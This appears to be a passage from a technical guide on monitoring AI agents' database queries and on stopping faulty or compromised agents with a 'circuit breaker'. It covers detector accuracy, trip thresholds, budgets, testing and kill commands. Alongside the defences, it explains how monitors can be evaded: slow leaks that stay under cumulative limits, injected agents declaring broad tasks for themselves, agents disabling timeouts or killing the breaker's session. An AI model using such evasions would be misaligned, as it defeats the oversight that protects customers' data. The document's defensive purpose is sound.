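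False alarms would be a bigger problem on a busy support desk. With DeepSeek-V3, the clinic test had a precision of 0.967 and a recall of 0.963. Together with the published accuracy, these scores imply about ten false alarms on 300 normal sequences, or 3.3 percent. At 600 tickets an hour, that rate would produce 20 false alarms an hour. If one ticket in a thousand involved abnormal behaviour, only about one alarm in 35 would be genuine. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites another detector that flagged 66.7 percent of harmless sequences. It also criticises TraceAegis for needing labelled templates for each kind of task.

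That objection matters most for agents that explore. Both test agents follow a fixed workflow, and that structure contributes much of the accuracy. Removing the levels lowered the clinic score with DeepSeek-V3 from 0.965 to 0.756. A reporting agent may call the same query tool ten times in a row, so the monitor would have to find the structure in the SQL, where the phases overlap and the order varies. The monitor suits the support agent much better because that agent follows four steps per ticket.

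TraceAegis also permanently keeps every relationship it learns between tools. After a change of model, it would still accept sequences that only the old model produced, unless the company rebuilt the profile from scratch.

Snowflake, a cloud data company, has published results for a detector that doesn't depend on a fixed workflow. A small, cheap model screens each sequence of actions and passes on the suspicious ones. A more capable model then examines these with additional context, including the user's permissions and role in the organisation.

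All the results come from two tests Snowflake ran on its own staff. One test covered about 6,000 sessions by employees whose job is to attack the company's systems to find weaknesses. The detector initially found risky activity by all of these employees but raised no alerts once it took their authorisation into account. The other test covered about 12,000 sequences from engineers, and the detector flagged three of them. One case was a real fault, in which an agent had terminated a process for all users of a shared workspace. The other two engineers were doing ordinary development work that resembled a search of the network for targets.

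The tests show that context can prevent false alarms, but they provide little evidence that the detector catches harmful behaviour. A detector that never raised an alert would also have passed the first test. Snowflake had three other models review every sequence and sent disagreements to people. This could have revealed missed cases, but Snowflake does not publish a miss rate. It now processes about 18,000 sequences a day and flags fewer than 0.2 percent, or about 36 at most. People can manage to review that many, but it is impossible to tell how many of the alerts are real.

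### Comparing queries with a declared task

The authorisation that cleared Snowflake's testers existed before they started work. Before each task, a company can likewise declare what the agent should need. The monitor then compares each query with that declaration and with the agent's past behaviour.

For ticket 48213, the declaration might allow the support agent to read that ticket and the customer who wrote it, change the ticket's status and add one line to its history. This makes normal behaviour much narrower:

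| Query | Compared with the agent's profile | Compared with the declared task |
|---|---|---|
| Reads ticket 48213 | Normal | Allowed |
| Reads ticket 48214 | Normal | Outside the task |
| Reads the address of a different customer | Normal | Outside the task |
| Reads the customer's card number in a payment dispute | Unusual | Allowed, if the declaration covers payment disputes |

The faulty copy that reads 600 extra tickets an hour would go outside its declared task as soon as it read the first extra ticket. The declaration can also keep the kill switch from tripping on rare queries that the task legitimately requires.

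*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) applies this idea to an agent's tools. It turns the user's request into a short-lived certificate that restricts the agent to whichever of its permitted tools the request justifies. The certificate covers the agent's actions but can't guarantee what happens to the data afterwards. The support agent could read an address as part of its task and then include it in a reply to the wrong person.

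The method fails if the agent can write its own declaration and nobody checks it. Suppose a ticket contains a planted instruction to collect passwords from other complaints. An agent that follows it could declare its task as "review all tickets for security problems" and request access to the whole table. Every query would then match the declaration. An agent that misunderstands its task causes the same problem, because its declaration will contain the same misunderstanding.

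Liu and colleagues propose that agents attach a "brief" to their queries, stating their goals and whether they are still exploring, so that the database can save work. This is sensible because a wrong brief mostly wastes time or reduces accuracy. A breaker that relied on the same brief would let the agent set its own limits, a risk that is easy to overlook because briefs are useful for other purposes.

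The declaration should come from a source that the agent can't change. For the support agent, this can be the ticketing system, which has a record of the ticket it assigned. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) proposes a more general design that combines the user's request, the workflow's instructions, the tool definitions and the system's state. Each source can fill in only its own part, so text in a document can't choose where data goes. The result can restrict the user's permissions but never extend them, so even a bad declaration gives the agent no more access than the user has, although that is still a lot if the user is a manager with access to every ticket.

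The monitor must also check the exact statement the database is about to run. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an early version of its system checked only the declared intention, so an agent could get approval for one action and carry out another. The study also found that each approval should work only once, because otherwise the agent can reuse it.

Declarations are hardest to write for the agents whose behaviour is hardest to profile. If a task requires three databases out of 66 and nobody knows which three, a narrow declaration stops the agent from finding them and a broad one permits almost anything. A compromise is to let the agent read the names and descriptions of all tables, but no rows until the user or another system approves the tables it has chosen. The user has to wait briefly, and the descriptions must be good enough to choose from. This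 approach would not prevent the disclosure in the tax example, because a manager who asks for tax totals by region has declared a task that covers both queries.

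## Choosing when to trip and testing the choice

The company has to decide how abnormal a query must be before the circuit breaker trips, whether the monitor compares queries with a profile, a declared task or both. A lower trip point stops more harmful queries but also more legitimate work. Because nearly all queries are legitimate, even a detector that is rarely wrong can stop far more legitimate queries than harmful ones.

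### Why most alarms are false

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), illustrates the base-rate fallacy with a medical test. The test is right for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy people, but only one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has about a 1 percent chance of being sick, because the 1 percent of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

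The same thing happens on a large database. Suppose it receives 10 million queries a day, 100 of them harmful, and the detector flags 99 percent of harmful queries and 0.1 percent of normal ones.

| | Queries a day | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 99 |
| Normal | 9,999,900 | About 10,000 |

Only about one alarm in a hundred is true. In general,

**share of alarms that are true = p × D / (p × D + (1 − p) × F)**

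where p is the share of queries that are harmful, D is the share of harmful queries that the detector flags, and F is the share of normal queries that it flags. Half the alarms are true when p × D equals (1 − p) × F. With these numbers, F has to be 0.00001 × 0.99 / 0.99999, or about 0.001 percent, which is one normal query in 100,000. Better detection hardly helps. If the detector caught all 100 harmful queries, it would raise one more true alarm a day, whereas lowering F to 0.001 percent would remove about 9,900 false ones.

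Axelsson reached the same requirement for a small computer network that produced a million log records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. With a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, two-thirds of alarms would be true if the detector found every intrusion, and 58 percent if it found 70 percent of them. He suspected that 58 percent was too low. Studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time, although nobody had tested this with intrusion detection. An automatic breaker acts on every alarm without anyone checking it first, so each false alarm stops somebody's work.

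Database detectors have improved since Kamra's method flagged about 17 percent of normal queries. *Hunting the Unknown* (Costante, den Hartog and colleagues, 2014) tested a simpler detector on 2.3 million real transactions from an IT company. It recorded how often each feature value, such as a table name or an hour of the day, occurred in each user's queries. In the test, it raised an alarm whenever a query contained a value missing from the user's training log. It detected all 107 malicious queries that the database's administrator had written and flagged 11,596 of about 705,000 normal ones (1.65 percent). Kamra's method flagged at least 12 percent of the same normal queries.

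Each alarm showed the value that caused it, and a security officer could mark that value as harmless. After seven such corrections, only 318 of the false alarms remained, about 0.05 percent of the queries, so a few values had caused most of the false alarms. Costante and colleagues counted the remaining alarms in the same set of queries, so the result doesn't show how many alarms new queries would raise. In a simulated hospital database, seven corrections lowered the false alarm rate only from 1.09 to 1.01 percent. Even 0.05 percent is about 45 times too high for the large database.

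The false-alarm rate a detector needs also depends on whether it classifies single queries or whole sessions. Suppose the 10 million queries come from 100,000 sessions, and the 100 harmful ones come from ten of those. One session in 10,000 is then harmful, and a session detector can flag 0.01 percent of normal sessions before half its alarms are false. For a detector of single queries, the limit is 0.001 percent, yet that lower rate produces about 100 false alarms a day, compared with about ten for the session detector. But a session detector has to wait until it has enough of the session to classify, and the agent may do its damage in the meantime.

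### What each mistake costs

People who review alarms may need half of them to be true, but a breaker doesn't. If a missed leak costs a thousand times as much as a false trip, a company may reasonably accept many false trips to prevent one leak. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Let p now be the probability that a particular query is harmful, C_false the cost of a false trip and C_miss the cost of letting a harmful query continue. Tripping costs (1 − p) × C_false on average, and not tripping costs p × C_miss. Tripping is therefore cheaper when

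**p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)**

Suppose a false trip costs the support company $50 in staff time and delays. The other costs in the table are also invented.

| Possible harm | Cost if missed | Trip when the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Reading one extra ticket | $100 | 33% |
| Copying the `tickets` table | $50,000 | 0.1% |
| Dropping the `tickets` table | $1 million | 0.005% |

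The trip point should therefore vary by query. The breaker should stop a possible `DROP TABLE` on the slightest suspicion, but let a query for a single ticket run despite considerable doubt. The cost of a miss should include only the loss that a trip can still prevent. If the agent has already copied 90 percent of the tickets, stopping it might save only $5,000, which would raise the trip point from 0.1 percent to about 1 percent.

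The rule also requires a real probability, which most anomaly scores are not. In the earlier naive Bayes example, the scores differed by a factor of 680 when the true ratio was about 12. A company could check what share of past queries with a given score were harmful, but few companies have had enough incidents for a reliable answer.

A more serious problem is that the rule treats each trip separately. On the large database, an average alarm has a 1 percent chance of being true, which is ten times the trip point for copying a table, so under the rule the breaker should trip on every alarm. The 10,000 false trips would cost $500,000 a day, and the 99 true ones would save almost $5 million if each prevented a $50,000 loss.

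This favorable result assumes that a false trip always costs $50. If the detector flags 0.1 percent of normal queries at the support desk, the agents' 2,400 queries an hour cause a false trip about every 25 minutes of work. Suppose each trip disables the shared `support_agent` role until an engineer has spent 15 minutes reviewing it. The desk then alternates between 25 minutes open and 15 minutes closed, which adds up to nine hours of closure a day. About 150 customers write in during each closure. If the agents have no spare capacity, the backlog never clears, and somebody will soon switch the breaker off.

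The harm from a false trip therefore depends on how many others there are and how much work each one stops. If every copy has its own role, the same detector stops each copy for 15 minutes about every eight hours, which reduces the desk's capacity by only 3 percent. A company can avoid the problem by first deciding how many false trips a week it can tolerate, then using the cost rule to choose among the trip points that stay within that number.

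### Adding up scores over a session

A breaker can also cut false trips by waiting for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that when few users are hackers, acting on every alarm is costly, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It instead proposes policies that involve waiting.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a standard way to combine weak evidence from several queries. The monitor keeps a running total S for each sender and updates it after every query:

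**S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)**

x_t is the anomaly score of query number t, and k is an allowance that the monitor subtracts for each query. The total S starts at zero and can't fall below it, so months of good behaviour can't offset an agent's later anomalies. The breaker trips when S exceeds a limit h. The table shows three senders with k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Scores of six queries | Total after each query | Result |
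|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Trips at the sixth query |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Never trips |
| 1.5, 0, 0, 1.5, 0, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0, 1, 0.5, 0 | Never trips if the pattern continues |

Scores vary at random, and a run of high ones can trip the breaker when nothing is wrong. The statistical software company SAS defines the average run length as the expected number of samples before a monitor signals. This should be long when behaviour is normal and short after it changes. SAS publishes tables that give both figures. In the next table, normal scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the average rises to 1.5 when the agent goes wrong. The twenty support agents send about 400,000 queries a week if they work day and night.

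| h (with k = 0.5) | Normal queries per false trip | False trips a week at the support desk | Queries until a true trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 335 | 1,200 | 4.75 |
| 5 | 931 | 430 | 5.75 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 160 | 6.75 |
| 11 | About 380,000 | 1 | About 12 |

The last row comes from a standard approximation because the published table stops at 6. Each extra unit of h makes false trips almost three times rarer and delays a true trip by only one query. *First-order optimal sequential subspace change-point detection* (2018) gives the general relationship, in which h grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. At the support desk, going from hundreds of false trips a week to one delays a true trip by about six more queries.

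How long those queries take depends on how fast the agent sends them. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) gives the example of a 60-sample delay, which lasts two months with daily samples and one second with 60 samples a second. A faulty support agent sends twelve queries in about a minute. If any one of them copies the whole table, the breaker trips too late. The breaker should therefore trip immediately on very dangerous queries and use a cumulative sum as well.

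Among methods with the same average time between false alarms, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) has the shortest worst-case average delay. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) adds that this result assumes independent observations, and that other methods are often faster when the change doesn't come at the worst moment. It also describes a version of CUSUM for losses that don't grow in proportion to the delay. This version could suit a leak, because the damage levels off once the agent has copied everything.

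An agent's queries are not independent of one another. A reporting agent that meets an unfamiliar table may have a good reason to send ten unusual queries in a row, but the total will rise as if each were separate evidence. One legitimate query with an extreme score can also trip the breaker immediately. The monitor can limit how much each query adds, but the company should still measure false trips on its own logs, since the published tables may greatly understate how often they happen.

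### Leaks that stay below the limit

If every query scores at or below k, which is 0.5 here, the cumulative sum stays at zero and the breaker never trips. An agent can also hide an abnormal query among normal ones, as the third sender in the example does. Suppose a support agent reads one extra ticket after every two normal queries, and the extra ticket scores 1.5 while the normal queries score 0. At its usual 120 normal queries an hour, it reads 60 extra tickets an hour without ever tripping the breaker. If all twenty copies do this, they read two million extra tickets in about 70 days. A fault that adds one unnecessary lookup to a routine produces the same pattern, even if the agents didn't plan it.

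Lowering k narrows the blind spot. In the tables published by SAS, changing k from 0.5 to 0.25 and h from 5 to 10 more than doubles the time between false trips. The breaker also trips slightly sooner when the average score changes by 0.25, after 125 queries instead of 142. However, it takes almost nine queries instead of six to detect a change of 1.5. A company can run both versions, although it will then get the false trips from both.

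*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's detector for employees who misuse their access, which combines scores differently. The researchers wanted a total that normal activity could not lower, so that an attacker could not hide bad actions among good ones. They group an employee's similar actions from the past seven days and add up the highest score from each group. This doesn't guarantee the property they wanted in every case, but they found that it works well. Because repetition adds little to the total, an employee whose browser sends many requests for one page doesn't look suspicious. For the same reason, the method would work badly on a support agent that reads a thousand extra tickets, since those actions are all similar.

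A slow leak can also become part of the profile. Kantchelian and colleagues tested this by adding copies of a simulated attack to the training data and labelling them as normal. With up to 16 copies, the detector could still find some of the attack if analysts checked one event in 10,000. With 256 copies, it did worse than chance. AWS recommends baselines that adapt to normal variation because they cause fewer false alarms than fixed limits, but these baselines could also rise gradually with the leak.

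A plain count over a long period works better here. Each support agent handles 30 tickets an hour, or 720 a day. If the breaker trips once a copy reads more than 750 different tickets in a day, each copy can read at most 30 extra a day. The twenty copies would then need about nine years to read two million. A busy day could cause false trips, but the company can avoid them by counting only tickets the ticketing system didn't assign to that copy.

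### Fixed budgets

A count like this is a fixed budget, a limit the company chooses in advance instead of deriving it from logs. For the support agent, the company might allow ten rows per query and one changed record per statement.

Prisma's *Built-in* describes row budgets that run inside an application's query tool, which counts rows as they arrive. An agent copying 5,000 rows a second would reach the example limit of 10,000 rows in two seconds, while a limit of ten rows would stop it almost immediately. The tool can also refuse queries that would return every matching row without a limit. According to Prisma, this check doesn't cover SQL that developers write by hand, so an agent that writes its own SQL would probably escape it too.

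A budget for changed records can be enforced before a transaction commits. If the agent sends an `UPDATE` that closes all two million tickets, the program between the agent and the database reads the number of changed rows and rolls the transaction back because it exceeds the budget. `DROP TABLE` doesn't report a count of deleted rows, so the company has to forbid it separately.

For query rate, a token bucket allows short bursts but limits the long-term average. The bucket holds a certain number of tokens and refills at a steady rate. Each query uses one token, and the breaker trips when a query arrives and the bucket is empty. Suppose each support agent has a bucket of 20 tokens that refills at four a minute. A normal copy sends two queries a minute, so its bucket is usually full. The faulty copy sends 12 a minute, and its bucket loses eight tokens a minute:

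| Minutes after the fault begins | Queries sent | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 24 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 30 | 0 |

By the time the bucket is empty, the copy has read 25 extra tickets. A burst of 16 queries, like those GPT-5.5 sometimes sent, passes if the bucket is full, but a burst of 100 does not. A token bucket can also miss extra reads, because an agent that sends exactly four queries a minute never empties it and can read 120 extra tickets an hour.

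If every query uses one token, copying the whole table uses no more than reading one ticket. Airbnb therefore deducts tokens for each request to one of its databases according to the work it causes, and rejects requests when the bucket is empty. Blocking a query before it runs requires an estimate of that work. Reynolds explains in *Behind the scenes* how PlanetScale's traffic control service makes this estimate. PostgreSQL's planner already gives every query a planned cost in arbitrary units. The service multiplies this by the ratio of processor time to planned cost in recent queries of the same form. If those averaged 200 milliseconds and 1,000 units, a new query with a planned cost of 50,000 units should take about ten seconds of processor time. If less than that remains in the budget, the service can block the query before it runs. Reynolds writes that the service must decide within microseconds.

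PlanetScale designed its budgets to prevent overload, and they measure how much work a query takes rather than how much harm it does. A query that reads one customer's card number takes almost no work and fits easily within any budget. A comparison with learned scores shows that limits on rows and changed records have the same weakness.

| What the support agent does | Row and record budgets | Learned score |
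|---|---|---|
| Copies the `tickets` table | Trips at the eleventh row | May trip, if the profile includes conditions or volume |
| Closes every ticket | Trips before the commit | May trip, if the profile includes conditions or volume |
| Reads a stranger's card number | Doesn't trip | May trip |
| Closes the wrong ticket | Doesn't trip | Doesn't trip |

Budgets are predictable. They need no training data, an engineer can see exactly why one tripped, and a new model version doesn't change the limit. Choosing the limit is harder. Cloudflare, which runs databases shared by many internal users, found that limits for individual users can be arbitrary and require a close understanding of their work. AWS warns that generic thresholds cause either false alarms or missed detections, and recommends choosing measurements to suit each agent. For a support agent, these could include how often it retrieves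 data about different customers, and for a data-analysis agent, how often its queries combine tables.

Starting with budgets makes sense for most companies because they stop the largest losses at little cost. Learned scores can then cover the small queries that budgets miss, with a trip point high enough to keep false trips rare.

### Testing before enforcement

A company can estimate most of these numbers before the breaker stops anything, and can begin by replaying old logs. It builds profiles from the earlier part of the logs, chooses the trip point on a later part and counts false trips on the most recent part. Counting false trips on the same queries used to choose the trip point makes the breaker look better than it is. The logs should include a busy day and a month-end report, because rare legitimate work causes many false trips. A replay can't show what an agent would have done after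 a trip, such as trying the same query in another form.

Old logs rarely contain enough real incidents to show what the breaker misses, so the company has to simulate some on a copy of the database. Good candidates include the `UPDATE` that closes every ticket, a fast copy of the table, 600 extra lookups an hour and a leak just below the limit. Ideally, the people who write the incidents don't know how the detector works. At Google, Kantchelian and colleagues had fifteen employees each choose a subject from a list, such as an unreleased device, and spend two weeks looking for sensitive information on it. The researchers deliberately gave them no detailed plans or specific targets, which kept the test largely independent of the detector.

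Next, the breaker runs on live queries without stopping them, and records when it would have tripped. PlanetScale's *Getting started* recommends creating the first budget in this mode, called Warn, and applying it to a low-risk workload such as analytics. It advises starting with generous limits and tightening them after observing what happens. Somebody has to review each recorded trip to decide whether it was false. Reviewing 430 trips a week at five minutes each would take 36 hours, which is a good reason to fix the trip point before going further. The agent keeps working after a recorded trip, so one fault can produce dozens of trips, which the company should count as one.

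The length of this stage depends on the false-trip rate the company wants to confirm. If a breaker makes no false trips in n independent queries, the company can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Confirming a rate below one in 100,000 takes 300,000 queries without a false trip, or a little over five days at the support desk. At the same confidence level, a breaker that catches all of 20 simulated incidents could miss up to 14 percent of similar ones. The test doesn't measure how well the breaker catches kinds of incident that nobody thought to simulate.

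The company can then let the breaker stop a few agents. Two of the twenty support copies would be a sensible choice, because the other eighteen can take over their tickets after a false trip. This stage mainly tests whether the breaker stops the agent and whether staff can restore access. The company will learn little about the rate of false trips, because a breaker that trips falsely once a week across twenty copies would do so only once every ten weeks across two. If nothing goes wrong, the company can add more copies and then other roles. It should repeat the tests whenever the model, the prompt or the tables change. AWS also recommends testing containment every quarter.

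Four measures are enough to compare one trip point with another:

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Time to trip | Time from the start of the first harmful query to the breaker's decision |
| Rows lost before the trip | Rows the agent received, changed or deleted in that time |
| False trips per week | Trips that stopped legitimate work, for each agent and in total |
| Incidents missed | Incidents with no trip, or with a trip only after the harm was complete |

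The company should report the slowest trip time as well as the median. If the breaker trips within 0.2 seconds in nine tests and after 60 seconds in the tenth, the median is 0.2 seconds, but at 5,000 rows a second the company would lose 300,000 rows during the 60-second delay. Missed incidents are the hardest to count in live use, because the company learns of them only when a customer complains or an auditor notices. A quarter with no known misses may mean the breaker works, nothing happened, or nobody has found the damage.

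### Evidence from live systems

The most detailed published results come from Google, where Facade has monitored employees' access to documents, internal websites and database tables since 2018. According to Kantchelian and colleagues, in its first weeks it detected several serious incidents that nobody had suspected.

Facade's reported false positive rate for single events is as low as 0.0003 percent, which would easily meet the requirement of 0.001 percent. But at that rate, Facade found only the most suspicious of the 980 events in the simulated attacks. If analysts checked one event in 100,000, they would find four of the 980. Even that is useful, because one event can start an investigation that uncovers the rest. When Facade instead ranked employees by their combined activity, and analysts checked the ten most suspicious each day, they found three or four of the fifteen attackers. This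 is impressive in a company with more than 100,000 employees, though it still missed at least eleven attackers.

A breaker would probably do worse with the same scores. Facade can rank a week of activity and pass the top ten names to analysts, but a breaker has to allow or stop each query as it arrives, before it can be compared with later ones. Facade also ignores the text of SQL queries and records only which tables they use, so it could not distinguish a query that reads one ticket from one that reads two million. Only 36 of the 980 attack events involved tables.

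Kantchelian and colleagues say that Facade does not apply to AI agents, because it relies on data about people's colleagues, meetings and managers. Even if it did, one of its methods for reducing false alarms would be risky for agents. If several people in similar jobs open similar files at about the same time, Facade treats their access as legitimate, since compromising several employees is much harder than compromising one. But copies of an agent share a model and a prompt, so one planted instruction or bad update could make them all misbehave together.

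There is less evidence on agents. Snowflake's detector monitors agents in daily use, but the company doesn't publish a miss rate. PlanetScale and Airbnb have described how budgets that reject queries in production control load, but not how well those budgets would stop an agent from stealing or destroying data.

No one appears to have published figures for a breaker that automatically stops AI agents on a production database. A useful study would report the four measures over several months, along with the number of queries and agents. It would also need staged incidents designed by outsiders, because real ones are too rare to show how many the breaker misses.

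## Stopping the query and keeping the agent out

When the breaker trips, the database may still be running the agent's query. The agent may also have other open sessions, spare credentials and a program that retries automatically. Stopping the agent can take several actions, because each one leaves some of these in place.

| Response | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Record the query | Nothing | Everything |
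| Slow the agent down | Part of the loss each minute | The agent's queries, at a lower rate |
| Hold the query | One query, until a further check | The session, with any open transaction |
| Refuse the query | One query, before it runs | The session and the agent's next query |
| Cancel the statement | One query that is already running | The session and the agent's next query |
| End the session | The session's query and open transaction | Other sessions and new logins |
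| Disable the role's login | New sessions under that role | Open sessions and other roles |
| Revoke a credential | New logins with that password, key or token | Open sessions and other credentials |

The milder responses are better suited to weak evidence because a mistake does less harm. Slowing an agent to 50 rows a second limits the loss during a 15-minute review to 45,000 rows, and a legitimate agent still gets its data, but later. But holding a query can delay other senders. If the agent has already changed ticket 48213 in an open transaction, the database locks that row until the transaction ends, and anyone else who wants to change the ticket has to wait.

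The last two responses don't stop a query that is already running. If an agent is copying the `tickets` table when the breaker disables its role, the copy continues to the end.

### Rules that choose a response

The company has to decide in advance which response fits which anomaly. Kamra does this with rules that consist of an event, a condition and an action. The event is an alarm from the detector. The condition can test who sent the query, from which program and address and at what time, as well as the command, tables and columns in it. The actions have three levels of severity:

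- low: do nothing, log the query or send an alert
- medium: let the query run but audit it (taint), or hold it until the user passes a further check (suspend)
- high: abort the query, disconnect the user, or revoke or deny permissions

A rule can also include a confirmation step. In Kamra's format, one for the support agent might look like this:

```
ON anomaly
IF role = support_agent_07 AND command = SELECT AND table = tickets
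THEN suspend the query
CONFIRM with a further check
ON SUCCESS run the query
ON FAILURE abort the query and disconnect
```

In Kamra's example, the further check is a second login. This would stop an intruder who sits down at an unlocked computer and doesn't know the password, but not an agent, whose client program usually has the password stored and would pass in milliseconds. For an agent, the ticketing system or a person would have to confirm the query.

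Another of his rules disconnects ordinary users whose reads of the system catalogs, the tables that describe a database's structure, are anomalous. Agents also read these tables when they explore a database, so they would need a milder rule.

Several rules may match the same query, and Kamra lets the administrator choose whether the most severe or the least severe one applies. If the most severe one applies, a rule meant as an exception can fail. Suppose one rule disconnects anybody who reads the catalogs and another takes no action when the reporting agent reads them. Both match the reporting agent's query, so the breaker disconnects it. To prevent this, the administrator has to exclude the reporting agent in the stricter rule's condition.

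Kamra's standard conditions don't include the anomaly score or the number of rows, though an administrator can add attributes. A kill switch would need both the score and the row count, because a query involving one extra ticket should get a different response from one involving two million.

Kamra's method searches the rules quickly. It evaluates each condition at most once, even if many rules share it. A true condition adds one to the count of every rule that contains it, and a rule matches when its count equals its number of conditions. A false condition eliminates every rule that contains it, so the method can skip conditions that only eliminated rules use. On an ordinary two-core computer, matching took less than 0.8 milliseconds in every test he plotted, and only flagged queries are delayed. He also tried evaluating the most widely shared conditions first, but this skipped about as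 many conditions and took slightly longer.

Protecting the rules takes more time. In Kamra's scheme for joint approval, a minimum number of administrators must together produce a digital signature for each rule. Checking one signature takes about 0.17 milliseconds, so checking 20 rules for every flagged query would add 3.4 milliseconds. Kamra prefers a separate process that checks all the signatures periodically. This avoids delaying queries, but an agent with administrator rights could alter a rule and use the change before the next check.

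### Permissions with a state

A database normally either grants a permission or doesn't, but Kamra gives each permission one of five states. If a role receives the same permission in several states, the state nearest the top of this table applies.

| State | What happens to a query that needs the permission |
|---|---|
| Deny | The database refuses it, even if another role grants the permission |
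| Suspend | The database holds it until the sender passes a further check |
| Taint | The database runs it and audits it |
| Grant | The database runs it |
| Unassign | The database refuses it, unless another role grants the permission |

The database stores the state with the table, so the state outlasts the session. If the breaker suspends the right of `support_agent_07` to read `tickets`, the database applies the same check after the agent reconnects, and the detector doesn't have to recognise the harmful query again.

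However, the suspension applies to a whole command on a whole table, so it also holds the agent's ordinary ticket lookups. In Kamra's prototype, passing the check releases one query but leaves the permission suspended, so the next lookup triggers the check again. This is tolerable during a short investigation, but a long suspension would delay every ticket.

By default, a suspension also applies to the roles from which the suspended role inherits. If all twenty copies inherit their permissions from a common group, suspending copy 07 would also suspend the group's permission. Kamra provides a neutral mode that confines the change to one role, and he suggests using it to respond to anomalies.

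In a test with 781 roles and 512 entries in a table's permission list, the modified check took at most about 97 microseconds, compared with 46 in ordinary PostgreSQL. The support company's list would be much shorter.

PostgreSQL itself has no suspended or tainted state. It can revoke a permission, which affects the sender's next statement but not the one already running. Revoking the permission from `support_agent_07` alone achieves nothing if the role inherits it from the group. The breaker has to remove the role from the group:

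`REVOKE support_agents FROM support_agent_07;`

### Cancelling a statement and ending a session

The main databases have commands that stop a sender in the middle of a query. In the table, `id` is the number of the session or its server process.

| Database | Cancel the statement, keep the session | End the session |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | `SELECT pg_cancel_backend(id);` | `SELECT pg_terminate_backend(id);` |
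| MySQL | `KILL QUERY id;` | `KILL CONNECTION id;` |
| SQL Server | No form of `KILL` does this | `KILL id;` |

In PostgreSQL, a session can run other queries after one is cancelled, while terminating the session also rolls back its open transaction and releases its locks, according to AWS's advice on long-running queries. The cancellation and termination functions both send a signal to the server process that handles the session. Crunchy Data's *System Administration Functions*, a copy of the PostgreSQL manual, notes that a result of `true` means only that the function sent the signal. To find out whether the session has ended, the breaker can give the termination function a time limit in milliseconds. The function then waits and returns `false` if the process is still running at the end of that time, according to Neon, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases.

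*Out of date advice about SIGTERM'ing backends*, a correction to the manual posted on the pgsql-docs mailing list, warns against killing a stubborn process through the operating system with `SIGKILL`, which ends a program without any cleanup. PostgreSQL treats this as a crash and forces its other server processes to quit, so stopping one agent this way would disconnect every customer.

MySQL's *KILL Statement* describes a slower mechanism. The command sets a flag that the session checks only at certain points. An `UPDATE` or `DELETE` checks it after each row it changes, so a statement that closes every ticket should stop quickly. A `SELECT` that sorts or groups its results checks it after reading each block of rows. `KILL` doesn't wait for the query to stop, so the breaker should check the list of sessions afterwards to confirm that it has.

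SQL Server reuses session numbers. If a breaker kills session 53 and repeats the command a few seconds later to be sure, the second command may end another sender's session that has since received the same number. Microsoft therefore advises checking progress with `KILL 53 WITH STATUSONLY`, which doesn't end any session.

The breaker also needs permission to stop other senders. In MySQL, an account without the `CONNECTION_ADMIN` permission can kill only its own sessions. If the twenty support agents share an account, one agent can therefore kill another's queries. An agent with `CONNECTION_ADMIN` could also kill the breaker's session. To prevent this, the company can give the breaker the `SYSTEM_USER` permission, because only accounts with that permission can kill sessions that have it. The breaker should always keep a session open, since a flood of queries may use up all the connections.

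### Time limits

The database can also stop some queries without a breaker. PostgreSQL's *Client Connection Defaults* describes five time limits, all off by default.

| Setting | What it measures | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| `statement_timeout` | Time from a statement's arrival until it completes | PostgreSQL cancels the statement |
| `lock_timeout` | Each wait for a lock | PostgreSQL cancels the statement |
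| `transaction_timeout` | Total length of a transaction | PostgreSQL ends the session |
| `idle_in_transaction_session_timeout` | Each pause between statements in an open transaction | PostgreSQL ends the session |
| `idle_session_timeout` | Each pause outside a transaction | PostgreSQL ends the session |

If the company gives the support agents a `statement_timeout` of two seconds, an agent that copies 5,000 rows a second gets 10,000 rows before the limit stops it, and it can then request the next 10,000. The limit usually won't stop a `DROP TABLE` either, because the command tends to finish well within two seconds. It does stop heavy queries that overload the database, and it works even if the monitor has failed.

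PostgreSQL lets any session change its own statement timeout, so an agent that writes SQL can remove the limit by first running `SET statement_timeout = 0`. The proxy or query tool should refuse that command.

The limits can also interfere with the breaker's own responses. When a proxy holds a query for review in the middle of a transaction, PostgreSQL counts the session as idle. If the idle limit is five minutes and the review takes 15, PostgreSQL ends the session and rolls back the transaction before the reviewer decides. It is simpler to roll back the transaction before the review and let the agent repeat all of it after approval.

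### What a rollback restores

Ending a session before its transaction commits undoes the transaction's changes, but cancelling only the current statement may leave earlier changes in place. In PostgreSQL, cancelling a statement makes the whole transaction fail, so the agent can't commit what it changed earlier. MySQL normally undoes only the cancelled statement, so an agent that has already deleted the history table's rows in the same transaction can still send `COMMIT` and make the deletion permanent.

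Rollback also depends on the type of table. Some older MySQL table types, such as MyISAM, don't support transactions, so rows changed before a kill stay changed. If the breaker stops the `UPDATE` halfway through such a table, a million tickets remain closed. Killing a repair or optimisation of a MyISAM table leaves the table corrupted and unusable until somebody repairs it.

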